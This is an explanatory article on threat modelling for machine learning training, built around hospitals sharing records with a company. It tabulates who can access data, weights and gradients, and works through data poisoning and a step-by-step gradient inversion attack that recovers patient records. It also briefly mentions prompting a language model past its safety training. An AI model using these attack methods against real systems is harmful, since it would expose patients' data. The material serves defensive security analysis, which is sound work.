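# Threat modelling of machine learning training: who has access to data and models in each setup

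## What threat modelling asks of a machine learning system

Threat modelling is a procedure for working out how someone could misuse, damage or spy on a computer system, and what its builders should do about it. Security engineers developed it for ordinary software and have since applied it to machine learning, where a program's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The assets in a machine learning system, meaning anything worth protecting, include the data, the training code, the trained model and the machines that hold them. For each asset, the analyst works out which parties can read, change or use it. A party is any person, organisation, machine or software agent that can act on the system.

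*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses medical records that train a diagnostic model as its example of a data asset. A hospital might train such a model on its own servers, on servers rented from a cloud company, or jointly with other hospitals. Even if the records and the model were the same in each case, the parties with access to them would differ.

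### The procedure

*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

To answer the opening question, a team describes the system and its parties. Teams often draw a data flow diagram, with shapes for components and outside parties and arrows for what passes between them. In the Open University's guide *What is Threat Modeling?*, the team first collects existing diagrams, requirements and design documents, and interviews colleagues if needed. Shostack accepts any kind of picture but wants each team to be explicit about its perspective. He wants the developers of a phone app to look for threats to the app, and the developers of its server to look for threats to the server, because each group can best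 fix its own part. That advice is harder to follow when several organisations train one model together, since there may be no team that can see the whole system, let alone change it.

The team then lists what could go wrong. To security engineers, a threat is a potential harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes the harm possible, and an attack is an attempt to exploit the weakness. Checklists such as STRIDE, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, help with the list. STRIDE sorts threats into spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. To avoid confusion about machine learning threats, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* draws threats to a system, such as theft of the model, separately from threats from it, such as phishing emails that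 it writes. Questions about access during training concern threats to the system.

For each threat, the team can mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Elimination sometimes takes very little work. In one of Shostack's examples, a company decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because it would have to secure them and would never use them again. The team starts checking its work with mechanical questions, such as whether there is a diagram, whether it found threats and whether anyone fixed them. Over time, it also checks whether penetration tests find fewer problems.

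Threat modelling produces a written document called the threat model. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU-funded research project SPATIAL, lists its usual contents: a description of the system, the parties who can interact with it, assumptions about how it works, threats, vulnerabilities, controls, and a way of validating all of this. The report recommends that teams update the document after a security incident, a new feature or a change of architecture. Moving training from a company's own server to rented machines would be a change of architecture, even if the training code stayed the same.

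### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines training as updating the weights to minimise the loss, which measures the gap between the model's output and the expected one.

A toy model with a single weight *w* can illustrate one training step. The model takes an input *x* and predicts *w* × *x*. Suppose *w* is currently 3, and a training record has the input 2 and the correct answer 10.

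1. The model predicts 3 × 2 = 6.
2. The training code computes the loss, here the squared error: (6 − 10)² = 16.
3. It computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this model the gradient is 2 × *x* × (*w* × *x* − *y*), where *y* is the correct answer, and it comes to 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss.
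4. It moves the weight a small distance against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8.

The model now predicts 7.6, and the loss has fallen to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many times, usually averaging the gradients of a batch of records, and a large model has billions of weights rather than one. Most large models are neural networks, which process an input in successive layers. The numbers that each layer passes to the next are called activations.

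Gradients and activations are intermediate values that nobody needs once training has finished. They still matter to a threat model because they depend on the training records. A different record would have given a gradient other than −16, so a party that sees gradients may learn something about records it never received.

### From data sources to deployment

Training is one step in the machine learning pipeline, which Marchal and colleagues draw as a chain running from data sources to the working model.

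**Data sources** supply private customer data, public collections and data bought from a vendor. Each source packages its records with a serialisation library, which converts data into a form that can be stored or sent, and then passes them on.

**The storage platform** collects the records from all sources into one dataset. Developers use some records for training and hold back others as validation data, to test the model on cases it has not seen. Cleaning and labelling also happen before training, and a label may come from another party, such as a user who corrects a wrong answer.

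**The training platform** consists of the machines and software that run training. It receives the dataset from storage and training libraries from outside suppliers. In many projects it also receives a pre-trained model, whose weights another organisation has adjusted for some general purpose. The platform produces a file of weights for deployment.

During **deployment**, a platform loads the model's weights, accepts inputs from users (usually through a programming interface), and returns predictions.

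The chain can also loop back, because developers retrain some models periodically, and others continuously, on data that arrives after deployment. A user of the finished system then becomes a data source for the next version. The Shostack + Friends Blog illustrates the danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter. The post says its diagram is probably not an accurate picture of how the material reached the model, but uses it to show that a missing data-quality process between the public and the training data is easy to spot once the data flows are drawn.

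### What there is to protect

Marchal and colleagues sort the assets in this pipeline into three classes, according to how much machine learning changes the job of protecting them.

- **Shared with ordinary software:** external libraries and tools, the platforms for storage, training and deployment, and the query interface. Conventional security can protect these.
- **Changed by machine learning:** the inputs to the deployed model, its predictions and the model itself. Ordinary programs have counterparts to all of these, but the counterparts behave differently.
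- **Specific to machine learning:** data sources, training and validation data with the processes around them, and pre-trained models.

The sorting helps divide the work, since a conventional security team can handle the shared assets without knowing any machine learning. It dates from November 2022, and hosted language models have since added assets to the list. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists six classes of asset for hosted language models: model assets, application assets such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, user data, training and customisation data, service resources such as computing time and billing, and behaviour, meaning the policies that the model should follow. Neither list includes gradients or other intermediate values. The omission does little harm when training runs on a single server, but it matters when these values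 travel between machines with different owners.

To security engineers, protecting an asset can mean protecting its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An email provider's spam filter, trained on customers' messages, can illustrate all three. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacks used in this example.

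**Confidentiality** means that only authorised parties can read an asset. An outsider who obtains the filter's weights or the customer messages used to train it breaches confidentiality. Marchal and colleagues extend the idea to a model's predictions, which should not reveal enough to let someone copy the model or reconstruct its training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls these "privacy" attacks, following researchers' usual term.

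**Integrity** means that an asset stays as its owner intended, without tampering. For a model, this includes behaving as intended under attack. A spammer who words a message so that the filter passes it as legitimate violates the integrity of the filter's predictions, even though the filter still works normally on other mail.

**Availability** means that authorised parties can use an asset when they need it. An attacker who makes a mail filter flag large amounts of legitimate mail has made the filter unusable, even if the software keeps running.

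Integrity and availability overlap for a machine learning model. Marchal and colleagues treat accurate predictions as part of availability, so a model that answers promptly but wrongly fails on both. They therefore list poisoning, which means altering training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves, as a threat to the integrity of the model and to both the integrity and the availability of its predictions.

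### Why learned behaviour enlarges the attack surface

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could interact with a system and affect it. Marchal and colleagues give four reasons why the attack surface is larger when a system learns its behaviour from data.

Information from the training data passes into the model, and from there into its predictions. Encryption and secure storage protect the records in a database, but they don't prevent someone from extracting information about those records from the model's weights.

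An attacker who can alter the training data or its sources can corrupt the model without accessing the training platform.

Models are also hard to verify. Programmers can look for flaws in source code by reading it, but they cannot read a file of weights in the same way. Testing gives statistical evidence that a model works as expected, but cannot prove that it produces the right output for every input. Developers who build on someone else's pre-trained model therefore cannot fully check what they have received.

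Finally, malicious inputs are hard to recognise. Developers use machine learning where they cannot write explicit rules for the data, so they also have no rule for telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. A system can check a picture's size and colour depth, but a malicious picture will pass those checks as easily as any other.

These arguments are based on how learning works, and none of them measures how much each factor adds to the risk. Later work has not solved the verification problem. NIST notes that widely used machine learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies, and that many defences are used simply because they appear to work. The most important point for assigning access is that information and corruption pass from data to model. A company may bar a contractor from its training records but give the same contractor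 the weights, without noticing that the weights contain some of the information it meant to withhold.

### How a party might behave

A threat model also needs an assumption about how each party will behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn from everything it sees. A malicious party may also depart from the procedure.

For example, an honest but curious operator of a training platform runs the training correctly and gives the customer the right model, but may study the records and keep a copy of the weights. Marchal and colleagues point out that such behaviour would be very hard to notice. They do not define "honest but curious", and they also apply it to an operator who distributes the copied model, which is hard to reconcile with following an agreed procedure. A malicious operator could also change the records, swap the finished model for another,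 or add a hidden function that leaks training data later. The label "malicious" also covers an attacker who breaks into an honest operator's server, since the attacker can then do everything that a malicious operator could.

Different branches of the field assume different attackers. According to Zhou and colleagues, work on cryptographic protection for hosted models assumes a curious provider, while work on model stealing assumes a malicious user and treats the provider as the victim. A defence designed for one attacker may therefore give no protection against the other, and a buyer who reads only that a system is "secure" cannot tell which attacker its designers had in mind.

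How a party behaves is separate from what it can access. Xiong and colleagues rank an attacker's control over data from weak to strong as reading it, injecting new items, modifying existing ones and corrupting it logically. A malicious user who can only send queries may learn less about patients than an honest-but-curious operator who stores every record. Parties can also collude by pooling what they can see or do. Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a model many queries to find an input that fools it, then sells the leftover queries and answers to someone building a copy of the model.

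### The training arrangements

The main training setups differ in where the training records, model weights and intermediate values go. An access table, with parties as rows and assets as columns, shows who can access what in each setup. Trust boundaries mark the points where data or commands pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Marchal and colleagues describe defining this access as one of the challenging steps of threat modelling.

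- **Training by one organisation:** a single organisation gathers the records and trains the model on machines that it controls.
- **Training on rented hardware:** the organisation directs the training, but the machines belong to a cloud provider.
- **Distributed training:** many machines train one model together, each working on a portion of the data or on a portion of the model.
- **Federated learning:** data owners keep their records, train local copies of a model and share only the resulting updates, which a central server or the owners themselves combine.
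- **Fine-tuning services:** a customer uploads records, and a provider uses them to adapt a model that it already hosts.

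## Access and trust boundaries: recording who can do what

Training arrangements are easier to compare when they involve the same parties. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold 10,000 patient records each. Company M wants to train a diagnostic model on all 30,000, and cloud provider P rents out hardware that M could use. The assets are the training records, the training code, the intermediate values, the final weights and the model's predictions. The definition of access in a table for these five parties must be narrow enough that two analysts would fill in the same cells.

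### Read, write and query access

Access is what a party can do to an asset in practice. It takes three forms.

- **Read access** is the ability to obtain an asset's content. An engineer at M who opens a patient record has it, and so does a thief who copies the file of weights.
- **Write access** is the ability to alter or replace an asset, which includes adding to it and deleting from it.
- **Query access** is the ability only to submit inputs and receive outputs, without seeing what produces them. A doctor at hospital A has query access to M's model if she uploads a scan to M's server and gets a diagnosis back.

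Query access is older than machine learning services. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971), an early paper on access control in operating systems, describes a customer who buys the use of a program "which he can only call, but not read". Lampson's example was a compiler whose seller charges by the number of statements compiled.

An analyst who enters "query" in a table should also note what the model returns, because some outputs reveal more than others. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "score-based" query access, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in each possible answer, from "decision-based" access, where the attacker sees only the answer. M's model would return "pneumonia, 83%" in the first case and "pneumonia" in the second. Someone looking for a small change to a scan that flips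 the diagnosis can use the scores to estimate whether each change brings the model closer to the wrong answer. Attacks that use only the decision also exist, but the attacker learns less from each query.

Write access varies too, since a party may be able to add records but not change existing ones. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. One attack added noise to 3% of the images, and the other appended the same number of noisy images (2,100) to the collection. Both made the trained network misread a noisy 0 as an 8, which shows that a party who can only add records can still do damage. Appending lowered the network's accuracy by 1.3% and altering lowered it by 1.8%, so appending was slightly harder to notice in a test. The difference is small and comes from one small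 network, although the paper also found a smaller loss from appending on a set of traffic signs.

Bitton and colleagues treat reading and writing training data as a single capability, "training data access". They list it as a requirement both for poisoning, where the attacker must write to the dataset, and for some attacks that determine whether a person's record was in the dataset, where reading part of it is enough. An auditor whom M allows to read the records but not change them could attempt these privacy attacks but not poisoning.

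### Ownership, entitlement and knowledge

Hospital A may own its records in the everyday sense and still have no control over the copy on M's server. Lampson treated ownership as a kind of access. In his scheme, the "owner" of a file can grant other parties the right to read or write it. He considered it unresolved whether an owner should also be able to take those rights away, though most systems of the time allowed it. Between organisations, taking access away usually depends on the party holding the copy. Once A has sent its records, M can read them until M deletes its copy.

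Legal entitlement is also separate from access. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines authorization as explicitly allowing or denying users access to resources. On a single computer, users can do roughly what they are allowed to do, because software checks each request. In Lampson's design, the program that handles files looks up the requesting party's rights and refuses to read the file if "read" is missing. No such program enforces a contract between a hospital and a company, so M could use the patient records for a second product even if the contract forbids it.

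An access table that recorded only permissions would hide that risk, so the table should record what each party can do alongside what it is permitted to do. Comparing the two gives the analyst a list of threats. In a Black Hat talk, Aggarwal (2005) defined a threat as the "inversion of any rule", so the rule that M may use the records only for the diagnostic model yields the threat that M uses them for something else. A party may also be permitted to do something it cannot do. For example, a contract might entitle hospital A to inspect the weights when M has never provided a way to do so.

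A party can know things about a system without having access to it. For example, if M deployed a published model unchanged, outsiders would know its weights without access to M's system. Bitton and colleagues list eleven kinds of access an attacker can have and, separately, levels of knowledge ranging from complete familiarity with the pipeline to a general idea of the model's task.

Many attacks need both knowledge and access. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate exactly how to alter a scan so that the model misreads it, but still needs query access to submit the altered scan. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can train a stand-in model on similar data, work out the alteration against the stand-in, and try it on the real model. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. Bitton and colleagues count having such data as a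 kind of access to the target system, even though the attacker may have collected it elsewhere. Having the data fits better under knowledge, since downloading a public set of chest scans wouldn't change any cell in M's access table.

The distinction affects what M can do about an attacker. M can close a former employee's account, but the person will still know how the model works.

### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

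A data flow diagram helps an analyst find where access passes from one party to another. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* describes it as a simplified view with just enough detail to show the system's security properties and attack surface. It recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. Its examples of trust boundaries include those between the public internet and a private network, and between two virtual machines on one computer. When a request crosses a boundary, the receiving side often needs to check who sent it and whether the sender is allowed to make it. It may also need to validate the data or refuse it.

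If M trains alone, the diagram has four main flows.

1. Each hospital sends a copy of its records to M's storage platform.
2. The storage platform passes the combined dataset to M's training platform.
3. The training platform passes the final weights to M's deployment platform.
4. Doctors send scans to the deployment platform and receive predictions.

M draws one boundary around its own systems and one around each hospital. The records in step 1 and the scans and predictions in step 4 cross a boundary, while steps 2 and 3 stay inside M. If M rented P's machines for training, steps 2 and 3 would also cross a boundary, because M would send the dataset to P and get the weights back.

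In *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) warn that the success of a STRIDE analysis depends on an accurate diagram, and that these diagrams cannot represent security-related design decisions. They also cite a study of Microsoft's technique that found a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of false negatives, meaning that most of the threats teams listed were real but the teams missed many others.

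An arrow also does not show what the recipient can do with the data. The arrow from hospital A to M looks the same whether M keeps the records for an hour or for ten years, and whether M's staff can open them or only the training program can. The analyst therefore needs a table alongside the diagram to record what each party can do with the data it receives.

### Microsoft's advice on training data

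Teams can also draw the outer edge of the diagram in the wrong place. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* at Microsoft to guide security reviews of products that use machine learning. They put training data stores and the systems that host them inside the threat model. They also tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and the organisation that provides it, because poisoning had no standard detections or mitigations and many developers relied on uncurated public datasets.

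In one of their examples, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker who breaks into the website can poison the company's training data at will. By the same reasoning, M should check the records from hospital A even if it fully trusts the hospital's staff, because M cannot tell whether someone else has broken into the hospital's database.

The guidance turns this into review questions. Several concern write access, such as who can contribute to the dataset and whether anyone controls the addition, updating and deletion of entries. Others concern recovery, such as whether the team could isolate contaminated records and retrain the model. Marshall and colleagues also observe that many attacks begin with legitimate query access, and they ask which customers and partners can reach the model and whether the team could revoke that access promptly.

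They present the advice on data as a change in how to view trust boundaries. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack wrote that this description puzzled him. He read the advice as a reminder that trust boundaries exist between a team and its data sources and that the team needs to keep track of all of them, which doesn't change what a boundary is. He suggested turning the question of whether a team trains on user-supplied inputs into an instruction to include the training data in the diagram. Shostack is right that the concept hasn't changed, but the advice is still useful to a team whose diagrams have always started at the login page, because the hospitals' databases would never have appeared in them.

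Shostack also objected to the emphasis on reviews, which implies that a security adviser arrives at the end of a project. He reworded some of the questions in the future tense, such as whether the team *will* train on user-supplied inputs. The timing matters in the hospital example because a hospital that dislikes M's answers can refuse to send its records, but cannot recall them once they are sent.

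In the same post, Shostack showed how a diagram can settle an argument about access. A companion document from Microsoft describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal, and states that the attack requires no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system as he imagined it, where an attacker could obtain a copy of the image and alter it, but would need write access to the hospital's store of clinical images to put it back. If the system instead let anyone upload a scan for diagnosis, query access would be enough. Microsoft and Shostack may have had different systems in mind, and neither could have noticed the difference without a diagram.

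### Flows inside a boundary

After drawing trust boundaries, analysts often concentrate on what crosses them. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) do this in a case study of a healthcare assistant built around a large language model. They divide the system into eight trust zones, including the users, the platform that stores health records, model management and data logging. They treat flows between zones as potential attack paths and assume that flows within a zone are secure "due to mutual trust".

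The assumption saves work because, as Shevchenko and colleagues note, the number of STRIDE threats can grow rapidly as a system becomes more complex. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes a small classifier built to recognise pictures of huskies. Microsoft's threat modelling tool generated 96 threats from the classifier's design.

The husky classifier also counts against the assumption. Five of the nine threats the author chose to turn into attacks concern files inside the system: reading the stored model, modifying it, denying having modified it, tampering with training images on disk, and planting a back door in the notebook file that holds the training code. An outsider would have to break in first, and the author considered some of the existing protections adequate. But a colleague with legitimate access could change the model file without crossing any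 boundary, and the author marked the denial threat as not mitigated, noting only a question about whether the system had any custom logging.

Khalid and colleagues point out that even if a cloud provider is trustworthy, another of its clients could intercept traffic, steal the trained model or interfere with training. An analyst who draws a single boundary around the provider's cloud and trusts the provider would miss this attacker.

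Trusting people also does not prevent their mistakes. Lampson remarked that a computer system would need no protection if its users were "friendly and infallible", but that real users and their programs are far from infallible. An engineer at M could accidentally overwrite the dataset with a test file without crossing M's boundary.

The assumption does less harm when the analyst draws finer boundaries. Nagaraja and Bahsi give model management and logging their own zones, so they examine many flows that a coarser diagram would hide. Lampson described the extreme case, in which every running program is its own protected area, so almost nothing is internal. Programs communicate only through messages, and the system attaches the sender's true identity to each one. He considered this a logically complete form of protection, apart from some practical flaws, but generally an inefficient one.

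A reasonable compromise is to ignore the flow between two components only if the same people administer both with the same credentials. An attacker who controlled one would then control the other, so analysing the flow between them would add little. M's storage and training platforms would meet this condition in a company of five people, but probably not in one of five thousand.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's scoring makes the assumption riskier. They reserve the lowest likelihood score, 1 out of 5, for attacks that need insider access or rare conditions. Their analysis would therefore omit an insider attack that stayed within one zone, and would give a low initial score to one that crossed between zones.

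### From the access matrix to Trike

The access table is based on Lampson's access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a user or program with its own set of powers, and each column stands for a protected object. Each cell lists what the domain can do to the object. In Lampson's example, domain 1 has "owner", "read" and "write" access to a file, and has given "read" access to domains 2 and 3.

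Each row of the matrix shows everything that one party can do, which M would want to know if someone broke into hospital B. Each column shows every party that can reach one asset, which M would want to know if its weights appeared on the internet.

Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. An object's owner can add rights to any cell in that object's column. A domain can pass on a right it holds if the right carries a marker called the copy flag. Lampson explained that if the flag did not exist, nobody could stop a faulty subordinate program from giving away access to everything it could reach. Even with these rules, a domain cannot prevent a subordinate from cooperating with an independent third party, as in Lampson's example of cheating on a test. Rules for passing on rights also make it harder to work out who could eventually gain access, and for sufficiently general rules no procedure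 can determine this in every case.

The copy flag works because one operating system enforces it. M could give a contractor read access to the patient records and forbid sharing them, but a person who can read a record can usually copy it. When the parties are separate organisations, read access should be treated as including the ability to pass the content on, unless a technical control prevents it.

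Trike, a method for security audits, adapted the matrix for threat modelling. Eddington, Larcom and Saitta (2005) published it as a draft in *Trike v1 Methodology Document*. As Shevchenko and colleagues describe the method, the analyst builds a table with actors as rows and assets as columns, and divides each cell into the actions of creating, reading, updating and deleting. The analyst marks each action "allowed", "disallowed" or "allowed with rules", and writes the rules down separately. The analyst then draws a data flow diagram and uses it to look for elevation of privilege and denial of service. Roughly, elevation of privilege means that an actor does something the table disallows, and denial of service means that an actor prevents someone from doing something the table allows.

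Lampson's matrix records the rights that a computer enforces, whereas Trike's table records those the designers intend. So for M and the hospitals, a Trike table would be the list of permissions to compare with the access table.

Trike also lacks an entry for query access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Selecting a Threat Risk Model for Your Organization, Part Two*, Trike's creators acknowledged a fifth action, "invoking", for systems whose core function includes moving code around and running it, but dismissed it because such systems were rare. Something very close to invoking is the most common kind of access to a hosted model, since most users never read or write its files. An analyst who used Trike's four actions unchanged would have nowhere to record that a doctor at hospital A can query M's model.

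Eddington and colleagues cautioned that parts of the method were experimental and not fully tested against real systems. Shevchenko and colleagues found its rating scales too vague for a formal method and its second version undocumented.

Trike's developers, Larcom and Saitta (2012), reported in its *FAQ* that systems with more than about a dozen actors and a dozen assets were difficult to model as one system, because a reader has to keep the whole picture in mind. A table of that size has 144 cells and, with four actions in each, 576 entries. They recommended breaking larger systems into smaller ones, but had not yet published how to do that without losing something between the pieces. An analyst with a hundred hospitals could instead give a single row to all hospitals with identical access, as long as a note records how many hospitals the row represents, because forty hospitals supplying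 bad records together are a different problem from one.

### A first table: company M trains alone

In the simplest arrangement, which doesn't involve P, each hospital sends M a copy of its records. M trains the model on its own machines and then hosts it so that doctors at the hospitals can submit scans.

| Party | Training records | Training code | Intermediate values | Final weights | Predictions |
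|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | read, write (own 10,000) | none | none | query | read (own) |
| Hospital B | read, write (own 10,000) | none | none | query | read (own) |
| Hospital C | read, write (own 10,000) | none | none | query | read (own) |
| Company M | read, write (all 30,000) | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Cloud provider P | none | none | none | none | none |

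"Query" in the weights column means the hospitals can use the model but cannot obtain the weights file. M runs the server that produces the predictions, so it has write access to them and could alter a diagnosis before the doctor sees it.

The column for training records covers both the hospitals' original records and M's copy of them. A hospital can change its records until it sends them, so it decides the content of a third of the dataset, but it cannot change M's copy afterwards. M can change its copy but not the hospital's original. Bitton and colleagues separate raw data from the dataset that the training program uses, and an analyst could do the same by splitting the column. Lampson regarded the choice of objects as a convention that depends on what each system needs to protect. One column is enough here because it shows both the hospitals' influence on the model and M's knowledge of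 the patients.

The access table has no column for the training platform, even though an attacker would want to control it. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* defines digital assets as things that an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner, and warns against treating an element of the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset. Bitton and colleagues, by contrast, count components such as data validation and model training among their fifteen assets. Microsoft's definition avoids double counting in an access table, because M's control of the training platform already appears in M's row as read and write access to the records, code, intermediate values and weights that pass through the platform.

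A cell marked "None" means no direct access, but a hospital that queries the model may still learn something about the weights or about other hospitals' patients from the answers. M's row treats the company as a single party, although its employees will not all have the same access.

### How other frameworks name the parties

An analyst looking for a ready-made list of rows will find that adaptations of STRIDE mostly start from assets or components. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani go through the data assets of a machine learning project, from raw data to the model's outputs, and ask how each could fail. They define authorization as a state in which only "authorized parties" can submit inputs and receive outputs, and integrity as a guarantee that "unauthorized third parties" cannot change the information a model uses or generates.

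These definitions don't specify who the authorized parties are, and they fit poorly when an authorized party is the attacker. For example, M has authorized hospital A to supply records. If A supplies falsified ones, no unauthorized third party has changed anything, so on a literal reading the integrity of the training data is intact. A table avoids this problem because it shows A's write access whether or not A has permission to use it.

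*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a separate framework with the same name, comes closer to naming parties. It divides a system into five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. External data providers belong to the last. A hospital that supplies records and later queries the model appears in two layers, so an analyst working layer by layer could miss that the same hospital can do both. The framework also calls for marking "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the data flows but does not explain how they differ from ordinary trust boundaries.

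Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz replace elevation of privilege with "alignment bypass", in which a user prompts a language model into acting against its safety training. This broadens the original category, which covers doing something without authorization. A user who succeeds may get harmful text but still has the same query access as before. STRIDE categories don't reliably show what access an attacker has. The husky classifier post lists misleading images under "spoofing" in one part and "tampering" in another, although the attacker needs only query access in both cases.

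Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS as a list of techniques for attacking AI systems, without a procedure for assessing a system. Nagaraja and Bahsi used ATLAS to compile possible attacks on the healthcare system they had modelled. In the hospital example, M could use such a catalogue in the same way, to find out what a party with a given kind of access might try.

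### Counting combinations of trust

Khalid and colleagues list four actors in the production of a machine learning system: cloud platforms, providers of intellectual property such as datasets and baseline models, hardware manufacturers, and users. They write that there are 15 possible threat models, depending on which of these actors are trustworthy.

The paper does not show the calculation. Each of the four actors is either trusted or untrusted, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In one of these everyone is trusted and there is no attacker to model, which leaves 15. Four of the 15 have one untrusted actor, six have two, four have three, and one has all four.

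The number of combinations grows quickly with more parties or finer distinctions between levels of trust. The hospital example has five parties, so it gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations. If each party could be trusted, honest but curious, or malicious, there would be 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Collusion adds more, because two untrusted parties may act separately or together. Khalid and colleagues' four actors would give 51 cases, counting every way the untrusted ones could group together. Their list also omits one of the attackers they describe, another client of a trustworthy cloud provider.

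Writing all 242 threat models is impractical, but the access table shows which ones a team can skip. When M trains alone, P has no access, so whether P is trusted makes no difference. Removing P reduces the 31 combinations to 15. The three hospitals have the same kinds of access, so the cases differ only in how many hospitals are untrusted, from none to three, and whether M is trusted. Excluding the case where everyone is trusted, that leaves 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 cases.

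The number falls further when one party draws up the threat model for its own protection. M does not need to defend against itself, so it considers only three cases, with one, two or three untrusted hospitals. Hospital A considers five cases. M may be trusted or untrusted, and none, one or both of the other hospitals may be untrusted, which gives six combinations, including one with no untrusted party that can be left out.

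## Indirect access: reaching one asset through another

When company M trains alone, the access table lists hospital A as having no access to hospital B's records, but doctors at A may still learn something about B's patients from the model's predictions.

A party has indirect access to an asset when it can reach that asset through its permitted access to another. This also happens in ordinary software. For example, a clerk who can see a company's total wage bill but not individual salaries can work out a new colleague's salary by comparing the total before and after she joins.

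In a machine learning system, four rules tell an analyst where to look for indirect access.

- A party that can write training data can partly write the weights. This holds if training uses the altered records, and the effect depends on how many records the party controls and whether anyone checks them.
- A party that can read the weights or query the model can partly read the training data. The weights must have kept something specific to individual records, and the party needs a way to draw it out.
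- A party that can read gradients can partly read the training data. This is easiest when few records contribute to each gradient, and it also depends on the design of the model.
- A party that can write the training code can write the weights and partly read the data. The code must run on the real records without anyone noticing its extra work. To read the records, the party also needs some later access to the weights or the model.

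An attacker can write weights through data, as when Khalid and colleagues' noisy digits made a network misread a 0 as an 8. It is less obvious how an attacker can read data through another asset. Gradients are one way, and in the simplest case a single division recovers the record they were computed from.

### Recovering a record from its gradient

A fully connected layer, one of the basic parts of a neural network, calculates *Wx* + *b*. Here *x* is a list of input numbers, *W* is a grid of weights, and *b* is a list of further weights called biases. If the input has two numbers, row *i* of the grid produces the output

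*z*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *b*ᵢ

Let *d* be the rate at which the loss changes as *z*ᵢ changes. The gradients then follow from how much *z*ᵢ changes when each weight changes slightly.

1. Raising *W*ᵢ₁ by a small amount *h* raises *z*ᵢ by *h* × *x*₁, so the loss changes by about *d* × *h* × *x*₁. The gradient for *W*ᵢ₁ is therefore *d* × *x*₁, and the gradient for the whole row is *d* × *x*.
2. Raising *b*ᵢ by *h* raises *z*ᵢ by *h*, so the gradient for *b*ᵢ is *d*.
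3. Dividing the row's gradient by the bias's gradient gives (*d* × *x*) / *d* = *x*.

Suppose *x* = (54, 120) describes a patient aged 54 with a systolic blood pressure of 120, and *d* = 0.1. The gradients are 5.4 and 12 for the row and 0.1 for the bias. Anyone who sees these three numbers can calculate 5.4 / 0.1 = 54 and 12 / 0.1 = 120, without knowing the weights or the patient's diagnosis. The division fails only if *d* is zero. In the first layer of a network, *x* is the record itself, and in later layers it is the previous layer's activations.

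### What batching changes

Averaging the gradients of a batch mixes its records. For example, the batch might also contain a second patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 150, for whom *d* is 0.3. The row's gradients then add up to 5.4 + 21 = 26.4 and 12 + 45 = 57, and the bias's gradients add up to 0.4. Averaging would halve all three sums and leave their ratios unchanged. Dividing the row's sums by the bias's sum gives (66, 142.5), a weighted average in which the second patient counts three times as much as the first. If the second patient's *d* were −0.05 instead, the division would give (38, 90), which resembles neither patient.

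An attacker can sometimes recover individual records from a batch's gradients, because a layer has many rows and each row mixes the records differently. Many networks also apply ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero, so a record that gives a row a negative output contributes nothing to that row's gradient. If only one record in the batch gives a row a positive output, dividing that row's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the record exactly.

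Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack on whole batches. "Gradient inversion" usually means recovering records from gradients. In the two-patient example, suppose one row is active only for the first patient and another is active for both. The attack would proceed as follows.

1. The attacker divides the gradients of the row that only the first patient activates, and obtains (54, 120).
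2. The attacker runs this record through a copy of the model with each possible label, until the calculated gradient matches the observed one. The match reveals the label and confirms that the result is a real record and not a mixture.
3. The attacker now knows that the first patient contributed 5.4, 12 and 0.1 to the shared row. Subtracting these from 26.4, 57 and 0.4 leaves 21, 45 and 0.3.
4. Dividing again gives (70, 150), the second patient.

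In a larger batch, each subtraction can leave other rows with a single unknown record, so the process continues until no such row remains. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a two-layer network whose first layer had 1,000 rows. The table gives the average share of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered.

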